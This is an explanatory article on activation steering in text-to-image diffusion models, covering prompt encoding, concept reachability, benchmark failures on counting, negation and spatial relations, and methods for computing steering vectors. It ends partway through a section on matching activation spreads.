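# Activation steering of text-to-image diffusion models: which concepts it reaches, where and when it works, and where prompting fails

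## How does a text-to-image model turn a prompt into a picture, and what does steering change?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, two well-known examples, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in repeated passes until a picture remains. In activation steering, the user controls such a model by changing the numbers that one of its layers outputs (its activations) while the model produces a picture. The user usually does this by adding a fixed array of numbers, the steering vector. Steering doesn't require rewording the prompt, and it leaves the weights, the numbers the network learned in training, unchanged.

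Steering is of interest because prompts sometimes fail to produce something that was in the training pictures, however the user words them. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small diffusion models on pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes and compared what prompting and steering could produce. They use "concept" to mean one value of one feature of a picture, such as "red" for the colour of the shape at the back. One of their captions, "a red triangle behind a green square", is short enough to trace through every step from prompt to picture.

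### From prompt to picture

The words first go to a text encoder, a language network that turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. The lists depend on context, so "red" gets slightly different numbers before "triangle" than before "square". For the shapes caption, the output is ten lists of 512 numbers, 5,120 in all. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used a ready-made encoder, T5-Small, without changing its weights. Larger models do much the same. Stable Diffusion has 123 million parameters in its text encoder and about 860 million in its image network, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The recent model in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL, a network that takes in pictures as well as text, again with frozen weights. In every case, the image network receives the encoder's array of numbers, not the words.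 Prompt space is the space of these arrays.

Next the sampler, the procedure that runs the network, fills an array the same size as the picture with random numbers from a normal distribution. This array is the starting noise. A different random seed gives different noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture.

The network can turn noise into a picture because its training consisted of estimating the noise in spoiled pictures. The recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, is short. Take a training picture x_0, pick a step number t at random between 1 and T, draw fresh noise ε, and mix the two:

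x_t = √(ᾱ_t) x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here x_t is the noisy picture and ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions of picture and noise. Each step s adds noise of variance β_s, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β_s) over all steps up to t. Ho and colleagues set T to 1,000 and increased β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the multipliers for the picture and the noise are about 0.95 and 0.32 at step 100, and 0.28 and 0.96 at step 500. By step 1,000 the picture's multiplier is below 0.01, so sampling can begin from pure noise.

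The network, written ε_θ (θ stands for its weights), takes in x_t, the step number t and the encoded caption y, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts θ to shrink the squared error:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

E is the average over pictures, steps and draws of noise. This loss has no term for concepts, so the model learns to link the word "red" with red pixels only to the extent that the word improves its noise estimate. If every blue shape in the training pictures is a circle, the model can use either "blue" or "circle" to estimate the noise in pictures of those shapes.

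To make a new picture, the sampler starts from noise x_T and works backwards. At each denoising step it runs the network on the current x_t, subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, and adds a little fresh noise:

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t, y)] + σ_t z

with α_t = 1 − β_t, z the fresh noise and σ_t its size (the last step adds none). Rearranging the mixing formula also gives an estimate of the finished picture at any moment, x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ)/√(ᾱ_t). Predicting the noise and predicting the clean picture are mathematically equivalent, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. When Ho and colleagues followed x̂_0 through a run, the large features of the picture appeared first and the details last.

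Most models in everyday use denoise a compressed version of the picture rather than its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One half of an autoencoder compresses pictures into a smaller array, the diffusion model works entirely on that array, and the other half turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which Peebles and Xie (2022) reused in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, reduces a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels (196,608 numbers) to a 32-by-32 array with four channels (4,096 numbers). Newer models also need fewer denoising steps. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps, and a distilled version, trained to match the full model, takes 4.

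### Inside the image network

Until about 2022, the image network was nearly always a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the array in stages while adding channels, its second half enlarges the array again, and shortcut connections carry detail directly from the first half to the second. The narrowest layer, in the middle, is called the bottleneck, and researchers call its activations the h-space. The U-Net that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained has 3.7 million parameters and four blocks in each half. It reduces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels to an 8-by-8 grid with 128 channels at the bottleneck, or 8,192 numbers. They chose to steer in the h-space because earlier studies had found directions there that correspond to recognisable changes in the picture.

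Text enters through cross-attention. Each position in the image array gives rise to a query, a list of numbers computed from the activations at that position, and each word's encoding gives rise to a key and a value. The position then receives a weighted mix of the values, with most weight on the words whose keys best match its query. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

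The queries Q come from the image, the keys K and values V come from the text, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. With the shapes caption, positions where the triangle is forming should ideally put their weight on "red" and "triangle", but the model isn't guaranteed to do this.

Models differ in where they have cross-attention layers. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) lists them at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8 in Stable Diffusion. The shapes model has its cross-attention in the middle block, and the h-space vector goes in immediately after that block, so the two places where Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues steer are close together. They would be much further apart in Stable Diffusion. The step number t enters separately, through the residual blocks that alternate with attention, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes.

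Most samplers also use classifier-free guidance. At each step, they run the network once with the prompt y and once with an empty prompt ∅, then use ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)) with s above 1. This strengthens the prompt's existing effect on the prediction but cannot add an effect the prompt doesn't have.

Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the compressed picture into square patches, turns each patch into a token (a list of numbers of fixed length), and passes the tokens through a stack of similar blocks. The largest version has 28 blocks and 1,152 numbers per token. With patches two cells wide, a 32-by-32 compressed picture gives 256 tokens, and the number of tokens stays the same through the last block. The network therefore has no narrow middle and no h-space, so anyone steering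 it has to choose a block.

That first diffusion transformer took class labels as input, and later models add text in different ways. PixArt-α kept cross-attention, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), while the MMDiT design runs text and image tokens through attention together, so information flows in both directions. Qwen-Image-2.0 is an MMDiT, and FLUX.1 works on the same principle. FLUX.1-dev, the base model in *Controllable Coupled Image Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025), has 19 double-stream blocks, which process text and image with separate weights, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of steering in FLUX.1, describes a second route for text, in which a pooled summary of the prompt is combined with the step number and adjusts the normalisation and gating inside the blocks.

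The change of design matters for steering because the text encoding no longer stays fixed throughout the model. In a U-Net with cross-attention, the same text encoding is available at every layer and every step. In FLUX.1, each block updates the text tokens along with the image tokens, so the text encoding is fixed only at the input to the first block.

*Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains that FLUX.1 also predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy array should move, instead of the noise. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes an image-editing relative trained only on a velocity target. Whether a network predicts velocity or noise makes little difference to the idea of steering, since either way it computes the next correction from activations that someone can alter.

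### Where a user can intervene

The machinery offers five places at which to change the outcome.

| Place | What changes | Example | Activation steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The words | Qwen-Image-2.0's Prompt Enhancer, which expands a short request into a detailed one | No |
| Text encoding (prompt space) | The text encoder's output | Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues add a vector to the encoded prompt | Yes |
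| Inner layer of the image network | Activations at that layer | The same study adds a vector at the bottleneck; *SHIFT* steers mainly the double-stream blocks of FLUX.1 | Yes |
| Starting noise | The random array x_T | Optimising the seed until the picture comes out right | No |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Fine-tuning the cross-attention layers | No |

An intervention counts as activation steering if it changes the numbers a layer outputs without changing the model's weights. Changing the starting noise does not count, because no layer produces that noise. Guidance is a borderline case because it alters the prediction at every step, but it does not count either, since it only recombines two outputs of an unmodified network.

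In prompt space, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues replace the encoding E(y_s) with E(y_s) + v_p, where y_s is the starting prompt, the text the model receives during steering, and v_p is a steering vector they optimise on example pictures. This is similar to prompting, because the vector enters the network by the same route as the words. But v_p can take any value in a space of 5,120 dimensions, while ten tokens from a fixed vocabulary can produce only finitely many encodings. Nearly all the values in that space correspond to no sentence, and experiments are needed to find out whether the network does anything sensible with them.

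### Two senses of "when"

When an intervention works can refer to its depth in the network or to how far denoising has progressed. The two are independent because every denoising step runs the whole network, from first layer to last. FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks, so generating one picture in 50 steps takes 2,850 block passes, and an intervention can be applied to any selection of them.

Authors do not always make clear whether they mean depth in the network or steps in denoising. The abstract of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues reports that certain concepts are "reachable only at certain stages of transformation". These stages are depths, though a reader could easily take them for denoising steps. The study compares steering at the text encoding with steering at the bottleneck, and at each place it adds one constant vector throughout sampling. *Controllable Coupled Image Generation via Diffusion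 Models* uses a separate control value for each of 50 steps and applies it to all the cross-attention modules alike, so its design can show how the effect varies by step but not by depth.

The separation is not complete. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues point out that their text encoding does not depend on t but the bottleneck's output does, so a constant vector at the bottleneck is added to different activations at every step. The step itself probably matters too. If large features form before details, a vector added after the layout has settled may be too late to move the triangle but might still change its colour. A model that samples in four steps has few late steps in which to test this.

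### A prompt that fails

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) report that PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer from 2023, drew a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry", even though it has cross-attention to carry information from the prompt to the image. They attribute this to the training data. Strawberries in pictures tend to be red, and unless captions spell out "red strawberry" or the data include strawberries of other colours, a network has little evidence that the fruit and the colour are separate things.

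This is a single picture from a model that is now three years old, and a current model may well get the colour right. But the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* still lists missing concepts among the common faults of current models on complex prompts, though it reports fewer of them in Qwen-Image-2.0. The model's developers sort failures by cause before repairing them. They collect more data if the training data lacked the concept, and they improve the module that rewrites prompts if the model could already draw the concept but the wording was at fault. We can't tell from one picture of a red strawberry which repair is needed.

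## What does it mean to reach a concept, and how often do prompts manage it?

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues define the reachability of a combination of concepts by a given method as the proportion of that method's pictures that contain every concept in the combination. They use a proportion because a model that draws a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one might draw a yellow one with the next random seed. Reachability depends on the method, so yellow strawberries could have a low reachability by prompting and a high one by steering in the same model.

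### Reachability as a share of pictures

The target "a red triangle behind a green square" combines four concepts: the colour and shape of the object at the back, and the colour and shape of the object in front. If a user runs the prompt 100 times with new noise each time and 62 of the pictures show all four, the reachability by prompting is 0.62. A picture of a blue triangle behind a green square counts as a failure, even though it shows three of the four concepts.

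If a method scores 0.62 on 100 pictures, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 0.05, so the true share probably lies between 0.52 and 0.72. If a second method scored 0.67 on another 100 pictures, sampling error alone could easily explain the difference. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues use 100 pictures per score but average over four models trained from different random seeds, which reduces the sampling error to about 0.024, although differences between the models add some uncertainty.

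The measure doesn't reflect variety, so a method that produced the same correct picture 100 times would score 1.0. This matters more for steering than for prompting because the steering vector comes from example pictures of the target, and a method that mostly reproduced those examples could still score high.

### Combinations missing from the training pictures

A model may have to draw a combination that none of its training pictures contained. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen.

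In an unseen combination ("compositionally out-of-distribution" in the papers), the training pictures show each concept in its proper role but never all of them together. For example, they might include green shapes at the back, triangles at the back, blue shapes in front and squares in front, but never a green triangle behind a blue square. The model only has to put the concepts together. Similarly, a yellow strawberry is an unseen combination for a model trained on pictures of yellow lemons and red strawberries but no yellow strawberries.

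Now suppose instead that the training pictures have red shapes only in front, as in a green square behind a red triangle. For this model, "a red triangle behind a green square" puts red in an unseen position ("positionally out-of-distribution"). The formal definition requires that some rearrangement of the target's concepts occurred in training, and the green square behind a red triangle is one. If no training picture contained purple, a purple triangle would fall outside both definitions.

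Applying these definitions requires knowing everything in the training set. Outsiders don't know this for the leading commercial models, which is a good reason to build a small dataset and train a model on it from scratch.

### Two test beds

Each picture in the main dataset shows two overlapping shapes on a black background. Each shape is a circle, triangle or square in red, green or blue, and the two shapes in a picture always differ in colour. That gives six colour pairs and nine shape pairs, or 54 combinations, with 1,000 pictures of each. At least 48% of the back shape stays visible. The image network is the small U-Net from the previous section, with its frozen text encoder.

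When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cut the number of pictures with a concept, they add pictures of the unaffected combinations to keep the total near 54,000. A fall in reachability therefore can't come from a smaller training set. Prompting scores above 0.9 when the data are balanced, so a much lower score in a later experiment is most likely due to the fault they introduced.

Small classifiers score each picture. One identifies the back shape, one the front shape and one the pair of colours, and a separate check rejects any picture that doesn't have exactly two colours besides black. People looked at the unclear cases. On 5,400 generated pictures with human labels, the classifiers were right 96.63% of the time, so their mistakes could shift a score by a few hundredths. Those pictures came from prompting two models trained on balanced data. The classifiers could be less accurate on steered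 pictures or pictures from models trained on faulty data, because these may look stranger.

The second dataset has 16,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labelled attributes. The dataset has 4,000 photographs each of men with hats, men without hats, women with hats and women without hats, with captions such as "a woman wearing a hat". The network has the same design but trains for 400 passes through the data instead of 70. On 2,400 photographs held back from training, the classifiers got the gender label right 94.6% of the time and the hat label right 97.2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both labels are right for about 92% of faces.

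The faces are closer to what people use image models for, but they make a weaker experiment in some respects. Their pose and lighting vary without labels, and they have no front or back positions, so they can't be used to test unseen positions. Scores also aren't directly comparable between the two datasets, because picking a combination at random gives 0.25 for faces and about 0.02 for shapes. A reachability of 0.3 is barely better than guessing for a woman in a hat, but about 15 times better than guessing for a red triangle behind a green square.

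### Reachability as a set of outputs

Engineers had a definition of reachability long before image models existed. In control theory, which studies how inputs drive a system such as a robot from one state to another, an output is reachable if some input produces it. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply this definition to generative models. They choose something measurable about the output, such as the number of dogs in a picture, and define the reachable set as

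R(x_0, U, t) = { y : some inputs u_0, …, u_(t−1) from U give y_t = y }

Here x_0 is the starting context, U is the set of inputs the user may choose from, t is the number of turns in the exchange (1 for a single prompt), and y is the measured value. A model is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every starting context.

The two definitions can give different results for the same model. If a prompt for seven dogs yields seven dogs in 6 pictures out of 100, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues would give seven dogs a reachability of 0.06 by prompting. In GenCtrl, seven is in the reachable set, and it would be even if the model never drew seven dogs when prompted for seven but always drew seven when prompted for twelve. Cheng and colleagues treat whether the output matches the request as a separate property, which they call calibration.

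Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the set by sampling. They draw prompts at random from a chosen mix and record the values that come out. They ignore values that turn up with a probability below some threshold p, and accept a probability δ of missing at least one of the others. With N possible values, the number of samples m has to satisfy

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

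A single sample misses a given value of probability p or more with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such values, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term. The first term is N because m samples can show at most m different values.

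For counts from 0 to 20, N is 21. With δ and p both at 0.05, log(0.05/21) / log(0.95) = −6.040 / −0.0513 = 117.8, so 118 samples are enough. If none of the 118 pictures has exactly 13 dogs, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the model produces exactly 13 dogs less than 5% of the time.

That conclusion holds only for the chosen mix of prompts. If the prompts request all 21 counts equally often, even a perfect model produces each count in only 1/21 of its pictures, or 4.8%. That is just under the threshold, so strictly speaking the guarantee covers none of the counts. Lowering p to 1/21 fixes this and raises the requirement only to 124 samples. The formula also tends to overestimate the number of samples needed. When Cheng and colleagues tested it on a language model writing text of varying formality, it gave 104 samples, but about 40 were enough.

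Cheng and colleagues point out that prompts are discrete and steering vectors are continuous, and that the sets they can reach differ in the same way. There are so many possible prompts, though, that this difference probably matters little in practice.

### Counts, places and saturation by prompting

Cheng and colleagues ran three tests on image models, all with prompts alone. In the first, prompts such as "White background. 7 dogs." covered 80 kinds of object and counts from 0 to 20, and an object detector counted the results. The best model, a FLUX model labelled FLUX-s, was off by an average of 3.52 objects for the median kind of object. That is about half the average error of 7 expected from drawing a random number of objects between 0 and 20. The correlation between the requested and actual counts was above 0.9 for the median kind of object, so FLUX-s drew more objects when the prompt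 named a larger number, but it often missed the exact number.

The models did worse on location. The prompts specified one object at the centre of the picture or in one of its four corners, but the models tended to put it in the centre whatever the prompt. They used the bottom corners less often and the top corners least. FLUX-s produced all five placements, but often not the one in the prompt.

In the third test, the prompts requested a percentage of colour saturation. *GenCtrl* calls saturation not controllable in its main text, but its appendix is more precise. FLUX-s and SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, produced pictures across the whole range from grey to vivid, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Every level of saturation was therefore in the reachable set, although a request for 30% was hardly more likely to give 30% than a request for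 80% was. Reachability as a share of pictures would have been low for any particular level. A user who wanted 30% saturation could still have generated many pictures and picked one that had it, because saturation is easy to measure.

### Where current models succeed and fail

Much of the older evidence that prompts fail no longer applies. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses short prompts about a few objects and their colours, positions and number. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the top score has risen from 0.61 at the benchmark's release to about 0.90. Some of the remaining errors come from the automatic scoring. *EPIC* (2026) reports an audit of 227 pictures that GenEval's scoring program had marked wrong, in which the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct. The audit didn't cover pictures marked right, so it can't give a corrected score. Still, simple prompts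 of this kind clearly no longer separate good models from bad ones.

Harder prompts still often fail. In *Everything in Its Place*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,230 prompts of about 60 words, each with ten spatial requirements, and tested 23 models on them. For each requirement, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, answered a multiple-choice question about the generated image. The best image model, Seed Dream 4.0, satisfied 62.7% of the requirements, compared with about 20% for guessing.

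Shorter prompts can also be hard if they contain a negation. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" on eleven openly available models, with 211,200 pictures in all. Their main score is the share of pictures that satisfy the whole prompt, which is the same as reachability by prompting. They also compute the share of prompts for which at least one of four pictures is right, which is closer to the idea of the reachable set.

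Both studies included Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, so they show which failures have faded since then.

| What the prompt requires | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Newer model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object's colour, shape or material, in a long prompt | 33.7% | 80.2% (Seed Dream 4.0) | Wang and colleagues |
| An object's position, in a long prompt | 19.5% | 57.2% (Seed Dream 4.0) | Wang and colleagues |
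| One object partly hiding another, in a long prompt | 15.6% | 33.8% (Seed Dream 4.0) | Wang and colleagues |
| A comparison of size or quantity, in a long prompt | 12.8% | 32.1% (Seed Dream 4.0) | Wang and colleagues |
| One positive statement | 36.1% | 76.3% (FLUX.2-dev) | Elfatairy and colleagues |
| One negated statement | 44.1% | 42.6% (FLUX.2-dev) | Elfatairy and colleagues |
| Two positive and two negated statements | 0.5% | 6.4% (FLUX.2-dev) | Elfatairy and colleagues |

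Models now mostly give an object the right colour or material. They have become much better at positioning objects but remain unreliable. Their results on hiding and comparison are still closer to guessing than to success, though the scoring may exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues count a requirement as met only if the vision-language model answers correctly in at least four of five rounds, and the model's balanced accuracy against human answers was only 73% on this group of questions. Their study dates from January 2026 and leaves out the newest commercial models.

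#### Front and back

The shapes captions all use the word "behind", a relation that is still hard for large models. In the tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, only 41.7% of pictures satisfied a single positive statement that one object is in front of or behind another. A network with 3.7 million parameters does much better on coloured shapes when its training data are balanced. The comparison isn't fair to the large models, because they have to handle real objects in depth and the scoring program fails a positive statement whenever the depth is ambiguous. Even so, it suggests that model size isn't the only obstacle. The training pictures and captions probably matter too.

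#### Negation

Models have hardly improved at handling negation. Nine of the eleven models did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement, and the two exceptions were both versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Accuracy fell most for colour, from 85.0% to 31.3%. Of all the statements that failed, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out. No model scored above 8.4% on prompts with two positive and two negated statements.

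Stable Diffusion scored 44.1% on negated statements, but some of its successes could be luck, because a model that ignores "non-red" will still draw many cups that aren't red. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a control prompt with no mention of colour would separate luck from understanding, but they leave that test for later work.

They also tried Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text encoder that other researchers had trained to handle negation. Overall accuracy went from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder. If the result holds, changing only the text encoding may not help much, because the image network may not use a distinction that the encoding already contains. Steering in prompt space could have the same problem.

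#### Counting

Good models can draw small numbers of objects, but their accuracy drops quickly as the number rises. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested FLUX.2 [klein], a small open model (four billion parameters), on 64 kinds of object. According to an automatic counter, the model drew exactly the requested number in 66% of pictures for two objects, 52% for four, 20% for six and 9% for eight. Automatic counters become unreliable on crowded pictures, and for requests from 12 to 30, this one failed to find any of the objects in 39% of the pictures. People who counted the objects in 80 pictures found the requested number in 13% of them, compared with 4% for the older Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

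*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of counting and covers numbers from 1 to 100. Its score is roughly one minus the relative error, so a picture can earn credit for a close count. FLUX.2 [dev] scored 0.56 on single-category prompts for 1 to 25 objects and 0.08 for 76 to 100. The five commercial systems scored below 0.75 in the lowest range and at most 0.16 in the highest. Some of these figures are dated, since the OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025. Half the prompts deliberately asked for complications such as blurred, cropped or overlapping objects, and human counters often disagreed on the most crowded pictures.

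Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that models draw too few objects because objects placed in the same spot merge into one. If a picture has room for M separate objects and the model places n objects independently, the expected number lost is about n(n − 1)/(2M). With room for 100, a picture of ten objects loses about 0.4 on average, while a picture of forty loses about 7. Prompts that asked for a grid did better than prompts that asked for a scene or a random arrangement (0.45 against 0.31 and 0.32), which fits this account but doesn't establish it. If this account is right, a model could represent the number 40 correctly and still fail to draw 40 apples. But merging can't be the only cause of wrong counts, because it doesn't explain why a model would draw too many objects, and it should rarely change the count in a picture of six.

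#### Rare combinations and rewritten prompts

It's hard to say how well current models handle unseen combinations, because their training sets aren't public. The nearest evidence comes from prompts that go against common sense. GenOlympiad, a set of 801 prompts by Hu and colleagues, includes a group of these, such as one for a football team celebrating after finishing with the lowest score. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image model, met every requirement on 27.8% of them, GPT-Image-2.5 on 23.0% and the open model FLUX.2 dev on 3.6%. Some of these situations may well occur in the training pictures, so the group only approximates a test of unseen combinations.

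The GenOlympiad prompts are meant to be as hard as possible, so low scores are expected. Nano Banana Pro led the image models with 23.9% overall, and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9%. GPT-6 Astra, which made its pictures by writing code for a web page, scored 40.5%, so the requests are not impossible.

In GenOlympiad, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol reworded each prompt first. This is their most useful result for judging the limits of prompting.

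| Group of prompts | GPT-Image-2.5, original prompt | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden calculation, such as 23 dice that sum to 131 | 6.5% | 55.8% |
| Against common sense | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2% | 24.3% |
| Spatial and three-dimensional reasoning | 18.4% | 12.5% |

The image network didn't change between the two columns, so it could already draw many of the things that the original prompts failed to produce. Most of the gain on hidden calculations presumably came from the language model doing the arithmetic and writing out the answer. Rewriting didn't help with the spatial prompts. The strict score fell, although a score that gives partial credit stayed almost the same (34.6% and 34.3%).

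A second rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought almost no overall improvement. Whether a search finds better wording therefore depends heavily on who or what does the searching, and one failed search doesn't prove that no wording works. In practice, researchers studying a large model can show only that the prompts they tried had a low success rate.

### Signals of a wrong count inside the network

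Prompting a model reveals only its output. In *CountSteer*, a paper for AAAI 2026, Boo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of success or failure in the activations. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures of one to four objects from prompts such as "three cats", and sorted them by hand into 200 with the right number and 200 with the wrong number. For each picture, they recorded the cross-attention queries, which the model computes from the image being generated, during the early denoising steps. The queries from correct and incorrect pictures had visibly different distributions.

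Boo and colleagues take this to mean that the model internally represents whether its count is right but doesn't use that information consistently. However, the queries come from the forming image, so they could instead reflect how crowded or well separated the objects are, which would differ between correct and incorrect pictures. Plots of two distributions are also weaker evidence than a test of how well the activations predict mistakes in new pictures.

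Boo and colleagues then tried to use the signal by adding the average difference between the two groups to the queries during the first ten of 50 denoising steps. On 100 test pictures, the share with the right count rose from 50% to 54%, and the average error fell from 1.125 objects to 0.94. The four-point rise could easily be luck, since the standard error of such a difference is about 7 percentage points if the two sets of pictures are independent. They left out numbers above four because Stable Diffusion 1.5 fails on them almost every time, but those larger numbers are the ones current models still get wrong.

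## How is a steering vector found?

Researchers can compute a steering vector from the activations that chosen prompts produce in the model, or optimise one on pictures that show the concept. The first method depends on the model already responding to those prompts, which limits the concepts it can bring out. The second doesn't, but it requires finding pictures, which may be hard for the concepts that the model can't draw.

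### Vectors optimised on pictures

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues find their vectors with the same noise-estimation task that trained the model. They freeze the network's weights, collect a set of pictures that all show the target combination, and pair every picture with the same starting prompt y_s. They then repeat four operations:

1. Take a target picture x_0, draw a step number t and fresh noise ε, and mix them into a noisy picture x_t.
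2. Run the frozen network on x_t and the starting prompt, with the current vector added to the chosen activation.
3. Compare the network's noise estimate with the noise that went in.
4. Calculate how the error depends on each number in the vector, and change those numbers slightly to reduce it.

In prompt space, the loss is

L_p = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y_s, v_p)‖²

where the network reads the text encoding plus v_p instead of the text encoding alone. The loss for the bottleneck has the same form, with v_h added to the bottleneck's output:

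L_h = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y_s, v_h)‖²

Training used this error to adjust all 3.7 million weights, but finding a steering vector uses it to adjust only the 10 × 512 numbers of v_p or the 128 × 8 × 8 numbers of v_h.

Suppose the starting prompt is "a green triangle behind a red triangle" and the target pictures show a red triangle behind a green square. Without a vector, the network estimates noise as if the picture showed a green triangle behind a red one, so its errors are large. The optimisation adjusts the vector to make the estimates fit the target pictures. In most of the experiments, the starting prompt already describes the target, and the vector only has to add what the prompt alone does not produce.

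The vector starts at zero, which is the same as plain prompting. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues run Adam, a standard optimiser, for 5,000 steps on the shapes, with a learning rate of 0.02. They use 100 target pictures and only 11 steps on the celebrity faces. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 they steer only in prompt space, with 200 pictures and 13 steps. Each Adam step changes each number in the vector by at most roughly the learning rate, so after 11 steps at 0.02 no number can be much further than 0.2 from zero. The short runs therefore limit how strong the vector can become, and results on the three models aren't strictly comparable.

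A low final loss doesn't guarantee that a vector works, and at the bottleneck, some vectors with a high final loss steered accurately. Vector length was a better guide there, as longer vectors tended to have lower reachability. Vectors in prompt space showed no such pattern.

The loss also has no term that isolates the concept. The vector may pick up any feature that the target pictures share and the starting prompt leaves out, because adding that feature can reduce the error. The shapes avoid this problem because every picture has the same black background. But if 200 photographs of beakers mostly show a white laboratory bench, the vector may add the bench as well.

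Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that target pictures may be hard to get. For Stable Diffusion, they took them from public datasets such as ImageNet and from images generated by Stable Diffusion itself and DALL-E. That is sensible for an experiment, but a user who can already get the right picture from another model needs steering less.

Pictures can also supply a change that depends on the prompt. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, train a small network on about 250 paintings in one style while the image network stays frozen. The small network turns the prompt into a code of 16 numbers, and from this code it computes a scale γ and a shift β for each of nine blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each block's activation then changes by

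Δ = s · f(t) · (γ ⊙ h̃ + β)

Here h̃ is the normalised activation, ⊙ multiplies element by element, s is the strength the user sets, and f(t) is a gate that suppresses the change in the early denoising steps. When s is zero, the model behaves exactly as it does without steering. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card and fits 0.88 million parameters, 0.1% of the number in the image network.

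### Vectors computed from prompts

The simplest prompt-based method subtracts one average from another. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". They run the model on both and record the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. For each layer and step, they average the outputs over all image positions and all prompt pairs, subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a vector v for that layer and step. Steering then replaces the activation x with

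x′ = x + αv

where α is the strength.

For example, suppose a layer outputs only three numbers. If two prompts with the concept give (5, 6, 1) and (3, 4, 3), their average is (4, 5, 2). If the matching prompts without it give (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 3), their average is (1, 1, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a new prompt produces the activation (1, 2, 5), steering with α = 2 changes it to (2.2, 3.6, 5). The third number stays the same because its average was the same for both groups of prompts.

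A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it (*EquiSteer*, 2026). Gaintseva and colleagues mainly want to remove concepts, and a fixed α would remove too much in some places and too little in others. They therefore measure how much of the concept is present at each image position, using the dot product of x and v. For the activation (1, 2, 5), the dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2v leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 5), whose dot product with v is zero. A variant of the method leaves the activation unchanged where the dot product is already negative.

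Because v is averaged over image positions, it contains no information about where in the picture a concept should appear. Mean differences are therefore better suited to a property of the whole picture, such as baroque style, than to the colour of one of two shapes. By contrast, the optimised v_h has separate numbers for each of the 64 positions at the bottleneck, and v_p has them for each word fragment.

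#### Matching the spread as well as the average

Adding the same vector to every activation can produce values that never occurred in training. Suppose one activation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on plain prompts, and an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 on prompts for cyberpunk pictures. Adding the mean difference of 5 turns a value of 4 into 9, which is four standard deviations above the cyberpunk average. The map x/2 + 5 would turn the 4 into 7, which is two standard deviations above the cyberpunk average, just as 4 is two standard deviations above the plain average.

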